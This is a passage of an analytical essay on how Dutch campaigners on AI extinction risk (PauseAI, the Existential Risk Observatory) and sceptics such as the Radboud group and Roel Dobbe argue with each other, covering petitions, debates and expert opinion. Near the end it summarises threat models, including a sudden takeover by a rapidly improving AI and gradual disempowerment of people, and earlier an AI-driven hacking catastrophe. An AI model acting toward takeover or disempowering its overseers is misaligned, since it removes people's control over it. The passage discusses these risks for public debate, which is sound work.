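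In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of both about the same. This is strange if they were really imagining the death of everyone on Earth, and suggests the existential risk remained rather abstract to them.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses, although five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments and newspapers. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a minister who spends a year negotiating a treaty on superintelligence has less time for a law on biased hiring software. Critics such as the AI Now Institute worry mainly about such choices.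 To test their claim, researchers would have to track how legislators, editors and funders divided their time and money before and after warnings of extinction became common.

People who want the public to demand stronger rules have a different reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. The authors suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend focusing on closer concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to distract people much from other problems.

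## How Dutch campaigners on extinction risk answered

In September 2024, the Dutch IT trade publication Computable reported the Ingenia Theorem under the headline *Radboud Universiteit ai wordt nooit slimmer dan mens* (2024) ("Radboud University: AI will never be smarter than people"). If the headline is right, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI are campaigning against something that cannot happen.

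Neither organisation appears to have replied publicly to the 2024 article or its authors. Both have answered people who think AGI is impossible, far away or hype. None of those answers addresses the proof, but some are also arguments against the Radboud group's conclusions.

### The campaigners

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory when Dutch newspapers rarely wrote about existential risk and AI. In 2021 it counted seven articles on the subject in the national print media that it had no part in. It added two of its own, in De Telegraaf and Het Parool, and reported this as a 29% increase. It also cited research in which 15 to 20% of readers changed their opinion after reading. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers, so this would be roughly 200,000 people if all of them had read the article in their paper, which is unlikely.

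Joep Meindertsma was a database engineer and the head of a software company. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he spent several years reading about AI safety before he founded PauseAI in 2023. PauseAI works with the Observatory, which hosted an evening with him, titled *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma*, at the Amsterdam debating centre Pakhuis de Zwijger. He and Barten also wrote an article calling for a pause in AI development.

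### Dobbe and Meindertsma in De Groene

The two camps came closest to a public exchange in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* on 30 November 2023. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), Colin van Heezik (2023) quoted both Meindertsma and Roel Dobbe, the Delft researcher named on the unofficial list of signatories to the letter to von der Leyen. The two did not debate each other directly, and neither mentioned van Rooij or the proof, which was then a three-month-old preprint.

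Dobbe said that talk of extinction distracts from existing risks. He said technology companies find it a convenient way to avoid regulation by shifting attention to possible future problems. He attributed the subject's popularity mainly to opportunism, since donors were giving millions to think tanks and offering students prizes and scholarships to work on it. Meindertsma answered that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers.

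They also disagreed about evidence. Van Heezik reported that in some surveys AI developers put the chance of extinction between 10% and 30%, and that critics such as Dobbe see no scientific evidence for such a risk. Meindertsma asked how much a lack of scientific evidence matters when the risks are so serious. He thought it was enough that people could imagine the scenarios.

Meindertsma and Dobbe came closest to agreeing about OpenAI, whose board had just fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. Meindertsma saw a struggle between people who wanted to make money and worried scientists, and took this as proof that the industry was not conspiring. Dobbe had little sympathy for those scientists' ideas about safety, but he too thought some people at OpenAI had wanted to commercialise its products less hastily.

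### Precaution without proof

Meindertsma argues that a catastrophe is conceivable and would be terrible, so people should investigate and take precautions before they have proof. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger deserves no attention until scientists have demonstrated it, because nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance by observing a few cases.

However, conceivability is a very weak standard. A pause could also conceivably delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Choosing between these possibilities requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. The cost of the precaution matters too. A small chance of catastrophe might easily justify paying a few hundred researchers but not stopping an industry worldwide.

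Dobbe complained that evidence for the danger was missing, while the Radboud group claims to have proved that the AI in question is infeasible. Meindertsma could not answer the group by asking whether proof matters. He would need a reason, such as those Guerzhoy gives, to doubt that its proof applies to people. Such doubts would make precaution relevant again, because being fairly confident that AGI is infeasible still leaves some risk.

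Dobbe also thought the proposed precautions were the wrong ones. Many researchers who fear extinction work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in line with human values. Dobbe replied that there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what setting. He wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study all kinds of AI risk. He used the term "safety washing" for a government making a show of caution while leaving companies free to do as they like.

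The comparison with a hammer goes too far, since a hammer does not carry out a plan by itself. Engineers can also design a bomb so that accidentally dropping it doesn't set it off. But Dobbe's point applies well to the scenario that worried Meindertsma most, in which criminals use AI to hack all sorts of systems, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants would not prevent this.

### Experts and politicians

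Barten and Meindertsma began their joint article by saying that people now widely recognise the existential risks of AI. They cited the statement by hundreds of industry and science leaders that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They added that the UN Secretary-General had echoed this concern and that the British prime minister was investing £100 million in safety research.

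These three pieces of evidence are not independent. Van Heezik notes that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the scientists' statement in a speech. If the scientists were wrong, a politician who relied on them would be wrong too, even if he spent millions.

PauseAI uses expert opinion more carefully in its *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, which asks readers to estimate how likely the risks are, compare their estimates with those of experts, and consider whether they can justify any large difference. This is good advice for someone who has not studied the question. The Radboud group could follow it and justify their difference with the Ingenia Theorem. PauseAI would then have to explain what is wrong with the theorem or with how the group uses it. The same page attributes most people's reluctance to act to emotion rather than logic, but this does not answer a mathematical argument.

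Expert opinion is also less one-sided than the campaigners' examples suggest. In a 2025 survey cited by the AI Now Institute, most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher could share that doubt and still think AI might cause extinction, if a new approach works or if the danger does not require AGI. The complaint that the European Commission named famous people instead of giving their evidence applies equally to campaigners who rely on a list of signatures.

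### The pace of progress

The Existential Risk Observatory organised a debate with Yoshua Bengio around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. It argued in the announcement, *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, that AI progress had been stellar and did not seem to be slowing down, so human-level AI might arrive sooner than many people realise.

PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a summary of an article by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, makes the stronger claim that, with continued progress, powerful AI is "inevitable at some point". This is close to the belief that the Radboud group set out to refute, and rapid progress alone does not establish it. Sprinters repeatedly lowered the 100 metres record during the twentieth century, but nobody expects a person to run that distance in one second.

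Calling powerful AI inevitable is also awkward for a group that wants to stop AI development. PauseAI presumably means that it is inevitable if nobody intervenes. The group adds that safety researchers need plenty of time even if AGI is distant. This argument is better because it does not depend on when AGI arrives, though it still requires AGI to be feasible.

Meindertsma told De Groene in 2023 that an AI with the potential to bring about the end of humanity might exist within a year. Nobody has shown that one existed by then. In early 2026 PauseAI still described a small but realistic chance that superintelligence was very close. Such statements are hard to refute. If the chance of superintelligence were 5% a year, the probability of three years without it would be $0.95^3$, or about 86%. If the chance were 50% a year, that probability would be only 12.5%. If campaigners gave numbers, others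 could check their record.

Meindertsma's concern about hacking has held up better. He said that shutting everything down would not take a superintelligence, only an AI that finds security flaws better than a good hacker does. In spring 2026, Effective Altruism Amsterdam's *Should we pause AI?* advertised an evening with Marnix van der Schoot of PauseAI. It described an AI that was finding vulnerabilities experts had missed for decades, and called this exactly the sign one would expect on the way to disaster.

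It is a sign that AI has become very good at finding vulnerabilities. But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, so optimists may have predicted it too.

The Dutch science journalist Bennie Mols, who belongs to neither campaign, cites AI progress against a different claim, that chatbots merely parrot patterns in language. He points out that models trained only to predict text acquired skills nobody had explicitly put into them, including arithmetic, reasoning and programming. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Mols thinks an unreliable chatter machine could not have done this.

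The Radboud group can reply that solving mathematics problems does not make a system human-like. That reply defends the theorem, but it does not reassure people worried about what such a system can do.

### Capability without human-likeness

PauseAI answers sceptics who think AI lacks creativity, emotions or consciousness by saying that an AI can be dangerous without emotions or consciousness. This is correct, but the Radboud group's proof does not depend on either. PauseAI also writes that there is no fundamental reason why AI could not keep advancing in every dimension of intelligence. The Ingenia Theorem is meant to be such a reason, so PauseAI contradicts the group's conclusion without answering the argument for it.

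Meindertsma's hacking scenario is a much better reply to the theorem, because a program can find security flaws without behaving like a person. He did not offer it as a reply, however.

However, the scenario does not lead to extinction. Meindertsma imagined a computer virus that disables or infects most of the world's devices, and feared what this would do to food supplies, work and communication. Many people could die, but some could live without the internet, as everyone did until recently. He told De Groene that he preferred to speak of "catastrophic risks", which include extinction and other disasters. This position is easier to defend, but he needs a further argument to convince people that everybody might die.

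### The petition that played down extinction

In June 2023 Meindertsma helped start a Dutch petition asking politicians to take control of AI, which gave him a chance to show that one campaign can address both present and future harms. The writer Bas Heijne and other well-known people signed it. Meindertsma's first draft gave more weight to existential risk. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version, so the organisers put much more emphasis on bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

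Even so, Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations concerned with technology and human rights, refused to sign. Van Heezik attributes this to such groups' strong dislike of talk about existential risk.

In this case, at least, present harms crowded out extinction rather than the reverse, because they were more popular. But an organisation that cares mainly about privacy may reasonably ask what a partner that changed its emphasis to attract signatures will campaign for afterwards. PauseAI's website gives some grounds for that question. On the environment, PauseAI writes there that AI is a problem both because of the immediate harm to people and because robots use so much energy that they accelerate the damage to the Earth.

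Felienne Hermans, a co-author of the position paper on AI in universities, raised the distraction argument in *The robots are coming…*, a column for the radio station BNR. The European Commission had repeated the sentence about extinction as a global priority while discussing the AI Act, and she wondered why it was suddenly talking about this instead of the dangers it had discussed before. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not address her question, because they tested what ordinary readers think, not what governments emphasise. But the Commission had not abandoned present dangers, since it was promoting a law about them at the same time.

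Dobbe's explanation fits the British government's response better. Sunak quoted the statement on extinction, promised an institute to study AI safety and said that he would not rush to regulate. The explanation does not fit PauseAI's demand for a legally enforced halt to training, which would restrict the companies far more than most rules about bias or privacy. But a politician can accept the campaigners' warning and ignore their demand, which would serve the companies well even though the campaigners intended the opposite.

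Critics sometimes mistake a warning about extinction risk for a demand to stop developing AI. In *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, the philosopher Gerben Bakker complains that doom-mongering about AI is dangerously fashionable, and he describes the scientists' statement as a call to stop developing AI now. Its signatories asked only that the risk of extinction become a global priority. They included Altman, who was not planning to stop developing AI.

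### Debates without opponents

The Observatory once filled the largest debating hall in Amsterdam, with 320 free seats, for an evening on extinction risk. The main speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who appeared by video link. Five people then joined a panel:

- Queeny Rajkowski, a member of parliament for the centre-right VVD;
- Lammert van Raan, a member of parliament for the Party for the Animals;
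- Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute;
- Nandi Robijns, of the Dutch interior ministry;
- Tim Bakker, a doctoral researcher in AI at the University of Amsterdam.

In an account of the evening, the Existential Risk Observatory explains that it hoped the experts would influence the politicians. It says it chose not to invite anyone sceptical of extinction risk because a sceptic might have made success less likely, and people could hear the opposing view elsewhere. Several visitors said they would have preferred more debate, since most of the panel members agreed with each other.

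The choice makes sense for a campaign with a budget under €2,000, and both politicians asked for a follow-up meeting. But a member of parliament who hears only from experts who agree with each other may conclude that all experts agree, and the evening did not test the Observatory's arguments against an informed opponent.

Brakel again appeared with a politician in a later Pakhuis de Zwijger programme, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, this time Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66. Parliament had unanimously accepted her motion asking for more research on AI safety. Meindertsma also spoke, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, took part remotely.

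The universities also held events on the subject. On 27 September 2023, three OpenAI researchers answered questions about existential risk in The Hague at Leiden University's *Live Q&A with OpenAI* (2023). The announcement included the question of how long people had before AI definitively surpassed their cognitive abilities, which presupposes that it will. The Radboud group would object to that assumption, and probably also to hearing about the risk from employees of a company that sells AI. But outsiders cannot easily find out what worries a company's researchers without asking them.

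### What each side wants

PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. It has organised protests outside the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one in The Hague. In the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (May 2025), Barten argued for an international treaty under which countries would accept restrictions that apply only in specified circumstances. A government that doubts AGI is near could sign such a treaty more easily than an immediate ban, because it would not expect the restrictions to take effect for a long time.

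The academics around the Radboud group direct their demands mainly at universities, asking them to keep AI products out of teaching and to end or reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. Universities could do all of this without slowing the training of frontier models, and students would still have today's chatbots to write their essays even if PauseAI got the halt it wants.

The two sides also have different standards of independence. In their open letter, Guest and van Rooij (2025) ask for scholarly discussion free of conflicts of interest from industry funding. Van Heezik reports that the Observatory received money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who owned part of Anthropic. Van Heezik suggests that concern about safety could help Anthropic compete with OpenAI, because Anthropic presents itself as the more responsible company. This is a real conflict of interest, though a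 strict treaty would restrict Anthropic too. The Observatory is also a campaign group and does not claim the neutrality that people expect of a university.

Both sides want to hold AI companies to account and believe that people can refuse what the companies offer, so they could support some of the same laws. Pim Haselager of Radboud defended European regulation in Vox's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, calling the rules far from optimal but good in their basic principles. PauseAI thinks that regulation often lags behind the technology, which is a reason to want stronger rules rather than to oppose these. However, the two sides do not seem to have cooperated, and the refusals to sign the 2023 petition suggest that having the same opponents is not enough to bring them together.

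By May 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory was examining its own case more closely. At its evening *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, it asked how exactly AI would cause human extinction and acknowledged that researchers disagree about the scenarios. It was compiling an overview of them with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, along with a classification of possible international agreements.

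One scenario was a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI. Another was gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions and work to AI until they can no longer take back control. The second scenario overlaps with the Radboud group's fear of deskilling, since people who have forgotten how to do a job cannot easily take it back from a machine. Gradual disempowerment would still require AI that can do most of the work, or at least people who believe it can.
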